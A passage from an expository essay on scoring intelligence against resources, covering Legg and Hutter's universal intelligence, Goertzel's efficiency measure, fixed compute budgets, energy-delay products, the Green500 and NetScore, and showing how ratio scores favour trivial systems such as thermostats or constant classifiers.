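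The net score also helps to explain why the thermostat does so well on the ratio. A system breaks even when p × R equals O, so its ratio score, O/R, is the highest price p at which it is still worth running. That price is 4×10⁻¹¹ bits per operation for mind B and 0.005 for the thermostat. The thermostat would therefore still be worth running at a far higher price than mind B would, but that has little to do with which of them is more capable.

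Prices also show why marginal returns are a poor way to rank well-run systems. If returns diminish smoothly, a system maximizes its net score by stopping when its marginal return falls to the price. At a price of 10⁻¹¹ bits per operation, a blind search should stop after about 144 billion draws, when it has about 37 bits and a net score of 35.6. Any other system with smoothly diminishing returns should stop at the same marginal return, however good its design. If they all did, marginal scoring would rank them equally, even though their net scores could differ greatly.

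This is a sensible way to decide which systems to run and for how long, but it requires a price for computing. The market price is in dollars per operation, so we would also need to know how many dollars a bit is worth. A bit gained in controlling a room's temperature is unlikely to be worth the same as a bit gained in designing a drug. Yudkowsky's objection to relying on market valuations applies here too. And if computing became ten times cheaper, mind B could go from last place to first without becoming any smarter.

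Even with a penalty per operation that ranks mind B above the thermostat, the net score fails the brute-force test. At 10⁻¹¹ bits per operation, a blind search can keep raising its score by making more draws, up to 144 billion. Copying raises the score even more easily. Thirteen thermostats in separate rooms have a combined net score of about 65, enough to beat mind B.

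## Goertzel's efficiency measure, hyperactive agents and fixed budgets

Yudkowsky and Hanson disagreed about how to account for resources, but both thought a measure of intelligence should do so. A year earlier, Shane Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter had published a measure that deliberately leaves resources out. Researchers who wanted to include them first tried dividing by resources again, then tried giving every system the same budget.

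### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define intelligence as how well an agent can achieve goals across a wide range of environments. The agent and its environment take turns: the agent chooses an action, and the environment responds with an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The formula is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

V(π, μ) is the total reward agent π can expect in environment μ. Universal intelligence Υ adds up these rewards over every environment a computer could simulate, giving more weight to simpler ones. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, so an environment that takes 10 more bits to describe gets about a thousandth of the weight. Nobody can compute K exactly in general, so the formula is a definition rather than a practical test.

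Legg and Hutter allow only environments whose rewards add up to at most 1, which removes the alternating program's advantage. One of their examples is an environment that rewards the agent whenever its action differs from the previous one, with each reward half as large as the last. Alternating is the best strategy there, but the ten-millionth alternation adds almost nothing, and a program that can only alternate gets little reward in other environments. Legg and Hutter rank Deep Blue below a very simple learner that keeps a table of which actions have brought reward, because Deep Blue can only play chess.

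A thermostat would also score very low, so universal intelligence passes the thermostat test. The highest possible score belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every possible future in every computable environment before each move. Universal intelligence fails the brute-force test because an agent that came closer to AIXI merely by using more computing would score higher. Legg and Hutter accept this, saying they don't care whether an agent uses a clever algorithm or a gigantic look-up table, as long as it works.

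Legg and Hutter consider it "either superfluous, or wrong" to add resource limits to the definition of intelligence. If limits are an unavoidable part of reality, every real agent already works within them. But if somebody discovered a vastly more powerful kind of computer, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. They add that we don't normally judge intelligence relative to resources. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, we wouldn't call it more intelligent than a human because its brain is smaller.

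The rat resembles the frugal agent in MIRI's comparison, which achieves as much as its rival with less, but the verdict here is the opposite. Legg and Hutter treat intelligence per unit of computing as a separate quantity, the "efficiency of intelligence", and call improving it a key goal of AI research. In *Watts-Per-Intelligence*, Perrier (2025) proposed a similar measure that divides a system's power consumption by its intelligence. Others still want resource limits in the definition itself. *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026), for example, defines intelligence as a "resource-bounded capacity" of a system that adapts to its environment.

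The claim that limits are superfluous doesn't account for an agent's speed. In Legg and Hutter's framework, the environment doesn't change until the agent makes its next move, so an agent that takes a century over each move scores the same as one that makes identical moves in a second. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) notes that AIXI also leaves out the computing an agent could save by doing some work once and reusing the results. *A Measure of Real-Time Intelligence* (Gavane, 2014) proposed letting the environment change at any step of the agent's computation. A slow agent then misses opportunities, so slowness can lower its score even though the measure doesn't divide by resources.

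### Dividing by effort, goal by goal

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel did divide. Goertzel (2010), in *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence*, introduced "efficient pragmatic general intelligence", and Goertzel (2021), in *The General Theory of General Intelligence*, restated it. With the subscripts left out, the formula is

Π(π) = Σ ν(μ) × γ(g, μ) × τ(T) × η(Q) × V ÷ Q

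The sum runs over every combination of environment μ, goal g, time interval T and quantity of resources Q. The other symbols mean the following:

- ν(μ) is the weight of the environment. It replaces 2^(−K(μ)), so that the measure can favor the environments a real agent is likely to face.
- γ(g, μ) is the weight of the goal in that environment.
- τ(T) is 1 if the length of the interval suits the goal, and 0 otherwise.
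- V is the reward the agent can expect from pursuing the goal over that interval.
- η(Q) is the probability that the agent uses Q units of resources. Goertzel combines time, memory and energy into this one number.

Because the measure divides reward by resources separately for each goal, achieving many goals adds little to an agent's score. Suppose there are a thousand equally weighted goals, each worth a reward of 1. The thermostat achieves one of them with 1,000 operations and fails at the rest, while mind A achieves them all with a trillion operations each. The thermostat scores 10⁻⁶ and mind A scores 10⁻¹², a million times less. The resources the thermostat uses on the other 999 goals don't lower its score, because zero reward divided by any amount of resources is zero. The two scores would be equal only if temperature control had a weight of one in a billion.

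An agent can also raise its score by giving up, because the formula multiplies V, the agent's expected reward over all attempts, by the average of 1/Q. Suppose one agent always spends 1,000 operations on a goal and always earns a reward of 1, for a score of 0.001. A second agent does the same half the time, but otherwise quits after one operation and earns nothing. Its expected reward is 0.5 and its average 1/Q is about 0.5, so it scores about 0.25, or 250 times as much as the first agent. Dividing each reward by the resources spent on that attempt before averaging would correct this, and the second agent would then score 0.0005.

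As an alternative to division, Goertzel mentions treating low use of time, memory and energy as further goals and balancing them against the rest. In one version, the aim is to find agents that can't improve on one goal without doing worse on another. Like Yudkowsky's partial ordering, this version would not rank the thermostat against mind A.

### Hyperactive agents

Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber (2011), in *Measuring Intelligence through Games*, cite Goertzel's measure as an example of weighting performance by the resources an agent consumes. They call this approach "seriously flawed" because a "hyperactive" agent can exploit it by acting randomly and extremely fast. Its rewards are low, but the score multiplies them by a large number.

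Suppose two agents play a maze game that awards 1 point for reaching the exit and nothing otherwise. One plans its route, and the other moves at random.

| | Planner | Random agent |
|---|---|---|
| Operations per game | 10⁹ | 100 |
| Share of games won | 90% | 0.1% |
| Points per operation | 9×10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻⁵ |
| Games played with 10¹² operations | 1,000 | 10¹⁰ |
| Total points | 900 | 10,000,000 |
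| Average points per game | 0.9 | 0.001 |

The random agent earns about 11,000 times as many points per operation as the planner. The two would tie on points per operation if the random agent won only one game in 11 million.

Hernández-Orallo (2010), in *On Evaluating Agent Performance in a Fixed Period of Time*, had made a similar point using the example of students taking a half-hour test. A slow student gets 4 of 5 exercises right. A second student answers 5,000 at random and gets 50 right, and a third rushes through 4 million and gets 4,000 right. Counting correct answers ranks the three in reverse order of accuracy. Hernández-Orallo argues that weighing accuracy against speed doesn't solve the problem, because whenever a score rises with speed, some very fast agent with very poor accuracy can beat a careful one.

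Averaging over the exercises removes this advantage, but it lets an agent gain by stopping early. An agent that guesses at random for rewards of +1 or −1 will average about zero if it keeps going, but it can expect an average of about 0.58 if it stops at the right moment while it is ahead. Hernández-Orallo's correction counts fewer of an agent's actions the longer it sits idle. If the agent stops halfway through the test, only the first half of its actions count, so the lucky streak that led it to stop is discarded first.

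### A budget and two phases

Schaul and colleagues prefer to give every agent the same limited budget and measure what it achieves within that. Their procedure has five steps:

1. The tester sets a total time budget for the environment. The unit should depend as little as possible on the hardware, and could be the number of processor instructions.
2. The agent starts in a learning phase, in which its rewards don't count.
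3. The agent chooses when to move on to the evaluation phase. It can't go back, and the tester resets the environment at that point.
4. The score is the agent's average reward over the episodes it completes in the evaluation phase. An episode is one full run of the task, such as one game. If the agent completes none, it keeps whatever reward it has collected so far, and if it never leaves the learning phase, it scores zero.
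5. The tester repeats this in a random sample of environments, in which simple ones are more likely to appear, and averages the results.

The learning phase lets an agent experiment without its mistakes lowering its score. Suppose a third agent plays the maze game using a million operations per game. With a budget of a trillion operations, it plays 900,000 practice games and wins 20% of them, then ends the learning phase and wins 95% of the remaining 100,000. It scores 0.95, ahead of the planner, although its average over all million games would be 0.275. An agent that doesn't learn can skip the practice. Scoring agents by their improvement instead would encourage them to play badly at first. The reset prevents an agent from ending the learning phase just before a win it can foresee.

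A fixed budget alone doesn't stop hyperactive agents from scoring highest, because when every system gets the same number of operations, ranking by total achievement is the same as ranking by achievement per operation. In the maze game, the random agent still collects about 11,000 times as many points from the same trillion operations. Similarly, the two trillion operations that mind B uses could run two billion thermostats in separate rooms, which would total 10 billion bits, compared with mind B's 80. Averaging over the rooms reduces the thermostats' score to 5 bits, so Schaul and colleagues' remedy needs both the budget and the average.

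It may still be vulnerable to agents that stop while they are ahead. Schaul and colleagues allow a version in which the environment pauses until the agent acts, so an agent could win its first game by luck and then do nothing. They prefer a version that keeps running and treats a late decision as a pass. Stopping is riskier there because the next game continues without the agent.

### Letting the time grow

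*Measuring universal intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, 2010) describes a test that doesn't require choosing a budget in advance. It is called an "anytime" test because the tester can stop it at any moment and get a score, which becomes more reliable the longer the test runs. The test uses environments with rewards between −1 and 1, in which a random agent's expected reward is zero. The first environment is very simple and lasts a microsecond. Each new one lasts 50% longer than the last, and is more complex if the agent's average reward was positive and simpler if it was negative. The score is the agent's average result across all environments so far.

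A hyperactive agent's expected score is therefore zero, however fast it acts. A slow agent also gets zeros until the environments last long enough for it to act, and those zeros count toward its average. This penalizes slowness much less than a ratio would. In an hour-long test of 52 environments, an agent that needs a second to act can earn rewards in the last 17, while an equally skillful agent that needs a millisecond can earn rewards in the last 34. Being a thousand times faster only doubles the score, and in a day-long test it multiplies the score by about 1.7.

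Because this test measures time in seconds, an agent can still raise its score by moving to a faster computer. If the budget were set in processor instructions instead, a faster computer would only finish the same work sooner. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe also describe a version that counts interactions rather than seconds, but it doesn't limit how long the agent thinks between them. They acknowledge that if time is ignored altogether, exhaustive search might be an appropriate method for an intelligent system.

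### Giving every agent the same actions

A commenter in a later forum discussion suggested defining intelligence as an agent's optimization power when the available actions, rather than the computing, are held equal. Someone who solves a puzzle by bribing the person in charge gets the reward, but isn't more intelligent than someone who can't afford the bribe. For an exact comparison, the agents would also need the same observations, or a sighted person would count as more intelligent than a blind one.

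This answers Hanson's question about how optimization power differs from wealth, and it would separate Stalin's own ability from the power of the Soviet state. But it deliberately treats a bigger brain or a faster processor as part of the agent, so brute force still raises the score. Another participant doubted that the line between an agent and its tools is clear, since people who lost their hands could no longer take notes or type a program, which would make it harder for them to solve problems that have nothing to do with hands. The score also depends on which actions are available, since mind B could do no better than the thermostat's 5 bits if it could only switch a heater on and off.

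### How large should the budget be?

A fixed budget of operations avoids these difficulties, but someone has to choose its size. The table shows how many bits each of our four systems would achieve at different budgets, assuming that a system achieves nothing until it has used its usual number of operations and gains nothing from further operations.

| Budget in operations | Thermostat | Blind search | Mind A | Mind B |
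|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5 | about 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 10¹² | 5 | about 40 | 40 | 0 |
| 2×10¹² | 5 | about 41 | 40 | 80 |
| 10²⁵ | 5 | about 83 | 40 | 80 |

The thermostat ranks above both minds when the budget is very small and below both when it is large. A fixed budget limits how many draws blind search can make, so it can't improve its rank at that budget by drawing more. But it still ranks first at 1,000 operations and again at 10²⁵, where it has made enough draws to catch up with mind B.

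Similar reversals occur with real systems. Guedes de Souza and Panisson (2026), in *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them*, tested four language models with limits of 64 to 4,096 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per answer. On grade-school math problems with a limit of 256 tokens, LLaMA-3.3 70B came first with 62% correct and GPT-OSS 20B came second with 49%. At 4,096 tokens, GPT-OSS came first with 95%. On graduate-level science questions, the smallest model, LLaMA-3 8B, led at 512 tokens with 21%, but LLaMA-3.3 70B led at 1,024 tokens with 41%.

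Some of the differences come from how much the models write rather than how well they reason. The researchers counted unfinished answers as wrong, and Qwen-3 32B ran out of tokens on 60% of the science questions even at the highest limit. On competition math problems at that limit, GPT-OSS led overall, but Qwen led on the problems that all four models finished. Models can also use different amounts of computation for the same number of tokens. LLaMA-3.3 70B has about nine times as many parameters as LLaMA-3 8B and does roughly nine times as much arithmetic per token.

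A budget can also leave some of the work uncounted. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) compared a single AI agent with a team of agents working in sequence. Both used Gemini 2.5 Flash with the same requested budget of thinking tokens. At 100 tokens the team answered 46% of the questions correctly and the single agent 33%, but at 1,000 tokens the single agent led by 55% to 51%. At 100 tokens, though, the team also wrote about 530 words of visible text, compared with about 140 from the single agent, so it may have done some of its thinking outside the budget.

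Changing the budget doesn't always change the ranking. In *Claw-Eval* (2026), which tests AI agents on practical tasks, GPT-5.4 beat Gemini 3.1 Pro at low, medium and high reasoning budgets. But its lead shrank from 25.5 points at the low budget to 4.3 at the high one, so a third model could easily have ranked above Gemini at one budget and below it at another.

Schaul and colleagues suggest using many budgets at once, with half of the environments getting the smallest budget, a quarter twice as much, an eighth four times as much, and so on. This again ranks the thermostat above mind A. If the smallest budget is 1,000 operations, only about one environment in a billion allows the trillion operations that mind A needs, so mind A averages about 3.7×10⁻⁸ bits. A thermostat that faced a room every time would average 5 bits, about 134 million times as many. That is close to its 125-million-fold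 lead on the ratio, because halving the weight each time the budget doubles has much the same effect as dividing by the budget. A broad sample of environments would lower the thermostat's average, but the thermostat would stay ahead of mind A unless fewer than about one environment in 134 million suited it.

With a single budget, agents get no credit for using less than they are allowed. MIRI's two agents would tie if both finished within the budget, even if one used a millionth as many operations as the other. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) gives a practical example from tests of AI coding agents. Across 312 runs, when the same agent and model ran repeatedly, the runs that used more of the computing budget tended to score higher, with a rank correlation of 0.55. This doesn't prove that the extra computing helped, because an agent may continue when its search is going well. The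 95 runs that used less than a quarter of the budget still completed all 40 of their permitted experiments, using methods that needed less computing, but they get no credit for those savings under a score based only on results.

Schaul and colleagues point out that if finishing sooner is valuable, the task's rewards can reflect that. The task's designer then has to decide how much reward a saved second is worth, which is the same kind of exchange rate that the net score required.

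## Performance per watt: energy-delay products and the Green500 threshold

Computer engineers also divide performance by resources, and they have run into a version of the thermostat problem. Calculations per joule is a useful measure for anyone who pays for electricity, but ranking machines by it favors slow chips and small computers. Chip designers responded by changing the exponents in the formula, while the organizers of the Green500 supercomputer ranking kept the plain ratio and set a minimum speed for entry.

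These metrics measure computation, not intelligence. One multiplication counts the same as another, so engineers avoid most of the difficulty of measuring achievement. They still have to decide how much extra output justifies a given increase in resources, and their answers also apply to bits and operations.

### Why the slowest chip wins

Raising a chip's voltage makes it run faster. In an idealized model, speed is proportional to the voltage V, so the time per operation (the delay, D) is proportional to 1/V. The energy per operation, E, is proportional to V², because each operation charges capacitors and the energy this takes grows with the square of the voltage. Halving the voltage therefore halves the speed but quadruples the number of operations the chip gets from each joule.

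The table shows one chip at three voltages, with every figure relative to full voltage. For the last two columns, lower is better.

| Voltage | Speed | Energy per operation (E) | Operations per joule | E × D | E × D² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 4 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 1/10 | 1/10 | 1/100 | 100 | 1/10 | 1 |

The same chip scores 100 times higher on operations per joule when it runs at a tenth of its speed. In real chips this gain has a limit, because they leak a little current all the time and a slower chip leaks for longer during each operation. Below some voltage, the energy per operation rises again. Leakage acts like the fixed overhead in the blind search example, which keeps the best size from being zero, though it is still very small.

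In a 1996 paper on the energy use of microprocessors, Ricardo Gonzalez and Mark Horowitz compared processors by the energy-delay product, E × D. Multiplying by the delay penalizes slowness, but not enough in the idealized model, where energy is proportional to V² and delay to 1/V. E × D is then proportional to V, so the score still improves as the voltage falls.

In 2001 Alain Martin, Mika Nyström and Paul Pénzes of Caltech proposed squaring the delay:

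E × D² ∝ V² × (1/V)² = 1

The voltage cancels out, so turning it up or down leaves the score unchanged. Only a change in the design can improve it.

Suppose chip X performs a billion operations per second at 1 nanojoule each, and chip Y performs two billion at 3 nanojoules each. X gets three times as many operations from a joule and has the better energy-delay product (1 against Y's 1.5), but Y has the better E × D² (0.75 against 1). Halving Y's voltage would slow it to X's speed and cut its energy to 0.75 nanojoules per operation, less than X uses. Y is therefore the better design, even though it is second on both operations per joule and energy-delay product.

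Yudkowsky's partial ordering would leave X and Y unranked, because Y is faster and X uses less energy. The voltage control makes it possible to rank them, because it converts speed into energy at a known rate. Doubling the speed takes four times the energy per operation, so E × D² stays the same.

The cancellation is exact only in the idealized model. In a more realistic one, speed is proportional to (V − V₀)^1.5 ÷ V, where V₀ is roughly the voltage at which the transistors switch on. As the voltage rises from three to six times V₀, the speed about doubles, the energy per operation quadruples and the energy-delay product doubles, but E × D² stays within 10% of its best value. Closer to V₀ the chip slows sharply, and at 1.5 times V₀, E × D² is more than four times its best value. The exponent of 2 is therefore a good approximation over a range of voltages, but outside that range E × D² can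 favor one voltage setting over another.

The principle is to find the adjustment anyone can make without improving the design, then choose the exponent so that this adjustment doesn't change the score.

### Which exponents favor growth

We can apply the same idea to bits and operations. A general score raises each to a power:

score = Oᵃ ÷ Rᵇ

Suppose a system increases its resources by 1%, and its elasticity of achievement is ε, so that its bits rise by ε percent. The numerator then rises by about a × ε percent and the denominator by about b percent. The score goes up if a × ε is greater than b, which means that it favors growth as long as

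ε > b ÷ a

A system gains by growing only if its elasticity is above b/a, which is 1 for the plain ratio because a and b are both 1. On a chip, speed is proportional to voltage and energy per operation to voltage squared, so the elasticity of speed with respect to energy is 1/2. The energy-delay product, E × D, corresponds to speed divided by energy, so b/a is 1 and slowing the chip down improves the score. E × D² corresponds to speed squared divided by energy, so b/a is exactly 1/2 and changing the voltage doesn't affect the score. Cubing the delay would lower b/a to 1/3, and the fastest setting would score best.

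If elasticity is constant, bits are proportional to R^ε and the score is proportional to R^(aε − b). Unless that exponent is zero, the score either always rises with resources or always falls, so the highest-scoring system is either the largest or the smallest. The AI that doubled its power each time it tripled its resources had an elasticity of about 0.63. Its plain ratio fell with each improvement, but ten such improvements would have raised its O²/R nearly 18-fold. An exponent of about 1.58 on the bits would have kept the score level.

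When elasticity falls as a system grows, the score peaks at the size where elasticity equals b/a. For blind search, elasticity is about 1 divided by the natural logarithm of the number of draws, so it falls from 0.14 at a thousand draws to 0.036 at a trillion. Each doubling of the number of draws adds one bit instead of multiplying the total by a fixed factor, so no single pair of exponents can keep the score constant at every size.

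A large enough exponent on the bits puts mind A above the thermostat. Mind A achieves eight times as many bits with a billion times as many operations, so b/a must be below about 0.1003 for it to rank higher. Raising the bits to the tenth power, while leaving the operations at the first power, is just enough.

| System | Bits (O) | Operations (R) | O/R | O²/R | O¹⁰/R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | 5 | 1,000 | 0.005 | 0.025 | 9,766 |
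| Three thermostats in separate rooms | 15 | 3,000 | 0.005 | 0.075 | 192 million |
| Blind search, 22,000 draws | 14.4 | 22,000 | 0.00066 | 0.0095 | 18 million |
| Mind A | 40 | 10¹² | 4×10⁻¹¹ | 1.6×10⁻⁹ | 10,486 |
| Mind B | 80 | 2×10¹² | 4×10⁻¹¹ | 3.2×10⁻⁹ | 5.4 million |

Squaring the bits barely reduces the thermostat's lead. Raising them to the tenth power ranks both minds above it, but a blind search with only 22,000 draws then scores higher than both minds, as do three thermostats. Copying has an elasticity of exactly 1, so it raises any score with a larger exponent on bits than on resources. NetScore, a rating for neural networks, also puts a larger exponent on achievement than on each resource.

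By the engineers' principle, the plain ratio is the right score when copying a system is the only easy way to adjust it, but not when the system can also use fewer resources by performing worse, as a chip does at lower voltage. The voltage exponent came from physics, and nobody has found an equally dependable law relating a mind's achievements to its resources.

### The Green500

The TOP500 list, published twice a year, ranks the world's 500 fastest supercomputers by their speed on High Performance Linpack, a benchmark in which the whole machine solves one very large system of linear equations. In 2006 Kirk Cameron and Wu-chun Feng, computer scientists at Virginia Tech, created the Green500, which ranks supercomputers by calculations per second per watt. The first Green500 list appeared in November 2007.

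In an article introducing the list that year, Feng and Cameron acknowledged that performance per watt could favor small systems, because a machine's power consumption grows at least in proportion to its size while its speed usually grows by less. They kept the ratio because it was easy to measure, but admitted only machines fast enough for the TOP500. This threshold excludes a pocket calculator or a single efficient chip, even if its performance per watt is high.

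According to TOP500's *June 2026* (2026), the Green500 ranking depends on a system's technology and not its size, but efficiency "tends to slightly decrease with system size", so smaller machines have an advantage over larger ones with the same technology.

Recent leaders have been fairly small by the list's standards. JEDI, a German development system, led in November 2024, when TOP500 (2024) ranked it 222nd by speed. It led again in TOP500's *June 2025* (2025). KAIROS, at the University of Toulouse, took the lead in TOP500's *November 2025* (2025) and kept it the following June. The table gives speeds in petaflops (10¹⁵ calculations per second) and efficiencies in gigaflops (10⁹) per watt.

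| Edition | Green500 leader | Speed | Efficiency | Rank by speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | JEDI | 4.5 | 72.73 | 222 |
| June 2025 | JEDI | 4.5 | 72.73 | 259 |
| November 2025 | KAIROS | 3.05 | 73.28 | 420 |
| June 2026 | KAIROS | 3.05 | 73.28 | about 445 |

JEDI, the JUPITER Exascale Development Instrument, helped prepare for JUPITER Booster, which is more than 200 times as fast but came 17th in the June 2026 efficiency ranking of TOP500 (2026), with 63.3 gigaflops per watt. Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, is the world's third-fastest computer and clearly a greater achievement than the small test system built from the same components, but it came 40th with 55.0 gigaflops per watt, while the test system came 20th with 62.7.

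### How much the small machines gain

Smaller machines have a real but modest advantage in performance per watt. KAIROS and JUPITER Booster have the same architecture, but JUPITER is about 328 times as fast and, judging by the two efficiency scores, uses about 380 times the power. The elasticity of performance with respect to power is therefore about 0.975, just below 1, the value at which size would make no difference. JUPITER is 14% less efficient than KAIROS, whereas mind A's ratio is 125 million times lower than the thermostat's.

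With an elasticity this close to 1, other factors can matter more. ROMEO-2025, which has the same architecture, is both faster and more efficient than the third-placed Levante GPU extension. Santos Dumont, a Brazilian machine with the same processors and type of network, reaches only 45.8 gigaflops per watt at 14 petaflops. HPC7, an Italian system, ranks sixth in the world by speed and 11th by efficiency. The ten most efficient machines rank from 85th to 451st by speed, with a median of about 244th, roughly as expected if speed had no effect on the efficiency ranking.

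Very large machines are more efficient than average. Seven of the ten fastest were among the 100 most efficient, whereas a random ten would include two on average. This is probably because institutions building the world's largest computers buy recent chips, which are usually more efficient.

The energy-delay scores that suit chips would work badly for supercomputers. If we multiplied energy per calculation by the square of the delay, JUPITER would beat KAIROS by a factor of about 93,000, even though KAIROS gets more calculations from each joule. It is easier to scale a supercomputer by buying more racks than by changing the voltage. Adding racks increases performance almost in proportion to power (an elasticity close to 1), so performance per watt stays nearly the same. Raising power to an exponent of about 0.975 in that ratio would give the two machines equal scores.

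### A line that has to move

A minimum speed has to rise as machines get faster, or it stops being useful. When the Green500 began, a machine needed about 0.0059 petaflops to make the TOP500. If the organizers had kept that minimum, a machine one five-hundredth as fast as KAIROS could now enter the Green500.

The organizers avoid this by tying the threshold to the 500th-fastest machine, so it rises as people build faster ones. TOP500's *Highlights* (2026) gives an entry level of 2.66 petaflops for June 2026, and the machine in last place had ranked 476th six months earlier. ServerNews' *Самый скучный TOP500 за всю историю, но с небольшим китайским сюрпризом* (2026), a Russian trade-press report, gives a threshold of 2.857 petaflops for November, up 7.3%. It rose even though TOP500 (2026) counted just 27 new systems that season, the fewest ever.

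A rising performance threshold can remove an efficient machine from the Green500 even if the machine hasn't changed. The French system Adastra 2 came third in November 2024, with 69.1 gigaflops per watt at 2.529 petaflops. That efficiency would have ranked fourth in June 2026, but by then the system was too slow to qualify. KAIROS was 14% above the threshold in June and less than 7% above it in November, and another 7.3% rise would exclude it too.

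The threshold also affects what people have reason to build or submit. Among machines with identical technology, the smallest one that qualifies scores best, so an operator who cared only about the Green500 would stop adding racks once the machine qualified. Operators can also submit part of a machine. The June list includes entries labeled "GPU only" and "GPU partition", which leave out sections that run on ordinary processors and would probably be less efficient.

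Another way to handle size is to divide the field into classes. The Graph500, which ranks computers by how fast they search networks of connected points, publishes separate efficiency tables for small and big data sets. Within a class, though, the ratio can still rank a small machine above a much faster one. In the small-data table of Graph500's *November 2025 Green* (2025), a one-node prototype from Peking University that draws 63 watts ranks above Todi, a Swiss machine with 272 nodes. Todi searches 60 times as fast, but it draws 79 kilowatts and comes last of the 50 entries.

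### A minimum number of bits

We can also set a minimum score for ranking systems by the ratio of bits to operations. If a system had to achieve at least 20 bits on a single task, both minds would qualify and the thermostat would not, so the ratio would easily pass the thermostat test.

But the incentive to stay near the threshold is far stronger here than among supercomputers. A blind search can reach 20 bits with about a million draws, which gives it a score of 1.9×10⁻⁵ bits per operation, about 477,000 times mind A's. At that point, the elasticity of bits with respect to operations is about 0.07, so doubling the operations nearly halves the score.

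Raising the entry line to 50 bits helps, because a blind search then needs about 10¹⁵ draws and mind B's ratio is about 900 times better than the search's. But mind A no longer qualifies, so the score can't rank it above the thermostat. A blind search that stopped at 40 bits can still qualify by making about a thousand times as many draws. It would rank last among the qualifying systems but above mind A, which has a much better ratio. An entry line therefore doesn't fully pass the brute-force test. It also depends on a sensible bit count, since the program that prints alternating digits clears any line we are likely to choose.

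The bits must come from a single task. If we added them up across tasks, ten thermostats in ten rooms would reach 50 bits and qualify with the same ratio as one thermostat. Linpack has a similar safeguard. The whole machine has to solve one system of equations, so its parts must keep exchanging data, and a warehouse of unconnected phones would not qualify even if their combined speed were high enough. The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark for AI agents also applies its condition to each task separately, giving credit for efficiency only on levels that the agent completes.

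## Accuracy per parameter: information density, NetScore and intelligence per watt

Neural networks for phones, cameras and drones have to run on little memory and power. Their designers have also looked for a single number that combines performance and resource use, usually measuring performance by accuracy. Accuracy is harder to inflate than a total of bits, because it stops at 100% and running more copies of a network doesn't raise it. But there is almost no limit to how small a network can be, so dividing accuracy by size can still give the top score to a useless network.

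### Information density

The simplest of these scores is information density, which Alfredo Canziani and colleagues proposed. It divides a network's accuracy by its number of parameters, the values it learns in training. *NetScore* (Wong, 2018) compares information density with plain accuracy and a new score across 60 image classifiers. The classifiers were tested on ImageNet, which requires sorting photographs into 1,000 classes.

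AmoebaNet-C was the most accurate network, more than 25 percentage points ahead of AlexNet, which won the 2012 ImageNet contest. Two versions of SqueezeNet, a network built to be small, had the highest information density.

Density works well for networks of similar accuracy. MobileNetV2 classifies about 72% of the images correctly with 3.4 million parameters, or about 21 percentage points per million. VGG-16, a leading network of 2014, is slightly less accurate and has about 138 million parameters, so its density is about 0.5. But MobileNetV2 is smaller and more accurate, so we could have ranked the two without dividing.

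Wong's complaint about density was that the number of parameters doesn't tell us how much computing a network needs. MobileNet has more parameters than SqueezeNet, for example, but uses fewer operations per image. NetScore therefore includes both:

NetScore = 20 × log₁₀ (a² ÷ (p^0.5 × m^0.5))

Here a is accuracy in percent, p is the number of parameters in millions, and m is the number of operations per image in billions. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. The top three networks on this score were SqueezeNext, CondenseNet and MobileNetV2. The SqueezeNets ranked much lower than they had on information density because they need more computation than the other efficient networks.

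Wong squared the accuracy because a network with very low accuracy is useless in practice, however small or fast it is. We can check whether squaring is enough by scoring a network that is as small, fast and useless as possible.

### A classifier that always gives the same answer

Suppose a program answers "goldfish" for every photograph. If the 1,000 classes are equally common, it is right 0.1% of the time. We can say it has one parameter, which stores the answer, and uses one operation per image.

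Its information density is 100,000 percentage points per million parameters, about 4,700 times MobileNetV2's. Its NetScore is also much higher. The table splits each NetScore into points from accuracy, parameters and operations.

| | From accuracy | From parameters | From operations | NetScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "goldfish" | −40 | +60 | +90 | 110 |
| MobileNetV2 | +74.3 | −5.3 | +5.2 | 74.2 |

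A tenfold improvement in accuracy adds 40 points, while a tenfold cut in either parameters or operations adds 10. Accuracy can't go above 100%, though, so it can contribute at most 80 points. A network that classified every image correctly could match the goldfish program's score only if it was tiny. For example, it could have 100,000 parameters and use 10 million operations, each about a thirtieth of MobileNetV2's figure.

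The limit on accuracy also affects comparisons between good networks. If we doubled MobileNetV2's parameters and operations, its accuracy would have to rise by a factor of √2, to about 102%, to keep the same NetScore. Even a perfectly accurate network with twice as many parameters and operations as MobileNetV2 would therefore score lower.

Cubing the accuracy instead of squaring it would put MobileNetV2 ahead of the goldfish program, by 111 to 90. But a program that always prints "goldfish" arguably has no parameters, in which case its score is infinite whatever the exponent on accuracy.

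Another remedy is to subtract the 0.1% accuracy expected from guessing, which would reduce the goldfish program's accuracy to zero. But a slightly better program could still score well above MobileNetV2. It could look at one pixel and answer "shark" if the pixel is blue and "goldfish" if it isn't. If it got 0.15% of the images right with three parameters and three operations, it would score 88 after the subtraction.

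Wong borrowed NetScore's logarithm from the decibel scale to turn a very wide range of values into manageable numbers. Because the logarithm applies to the whole ratio, it changes the spacing between scores but not their order. Taking the logarithm of the resources alone, however, can change the order.

*How green is continual learning, really?* (Trinci, Magistri and colleagues, 2024) compares ways to teach a vision model new classes without making it forget the old ones. Its Energy NetScore replaces parameters and operations with measured energy. It has no minimum accuracy either, so a program that used almost no energy could score very highly with a few lucky answers. This didn't matter much in the study, because every method started from the same large pretrained model.

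### A contest scored by accuracy per watt-hour

*Low-Power Computer Vision* (Alyamkin, Ardi and colleagues, 2019) describes the Low-Power Image Recognition Challenge, which began in 2015 and had teams compete on a ratio like this. Each team had 10 minutes to find objects in thousands of photographs. Its score was its mean average precision, an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 100%, divided by the energy it used.

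| Champion | Accuracy | Energy (watt-hours) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 3.0% | 1.634 | 0.018 |
| 2016 | 3.5% | 0.789 | 0.044 |
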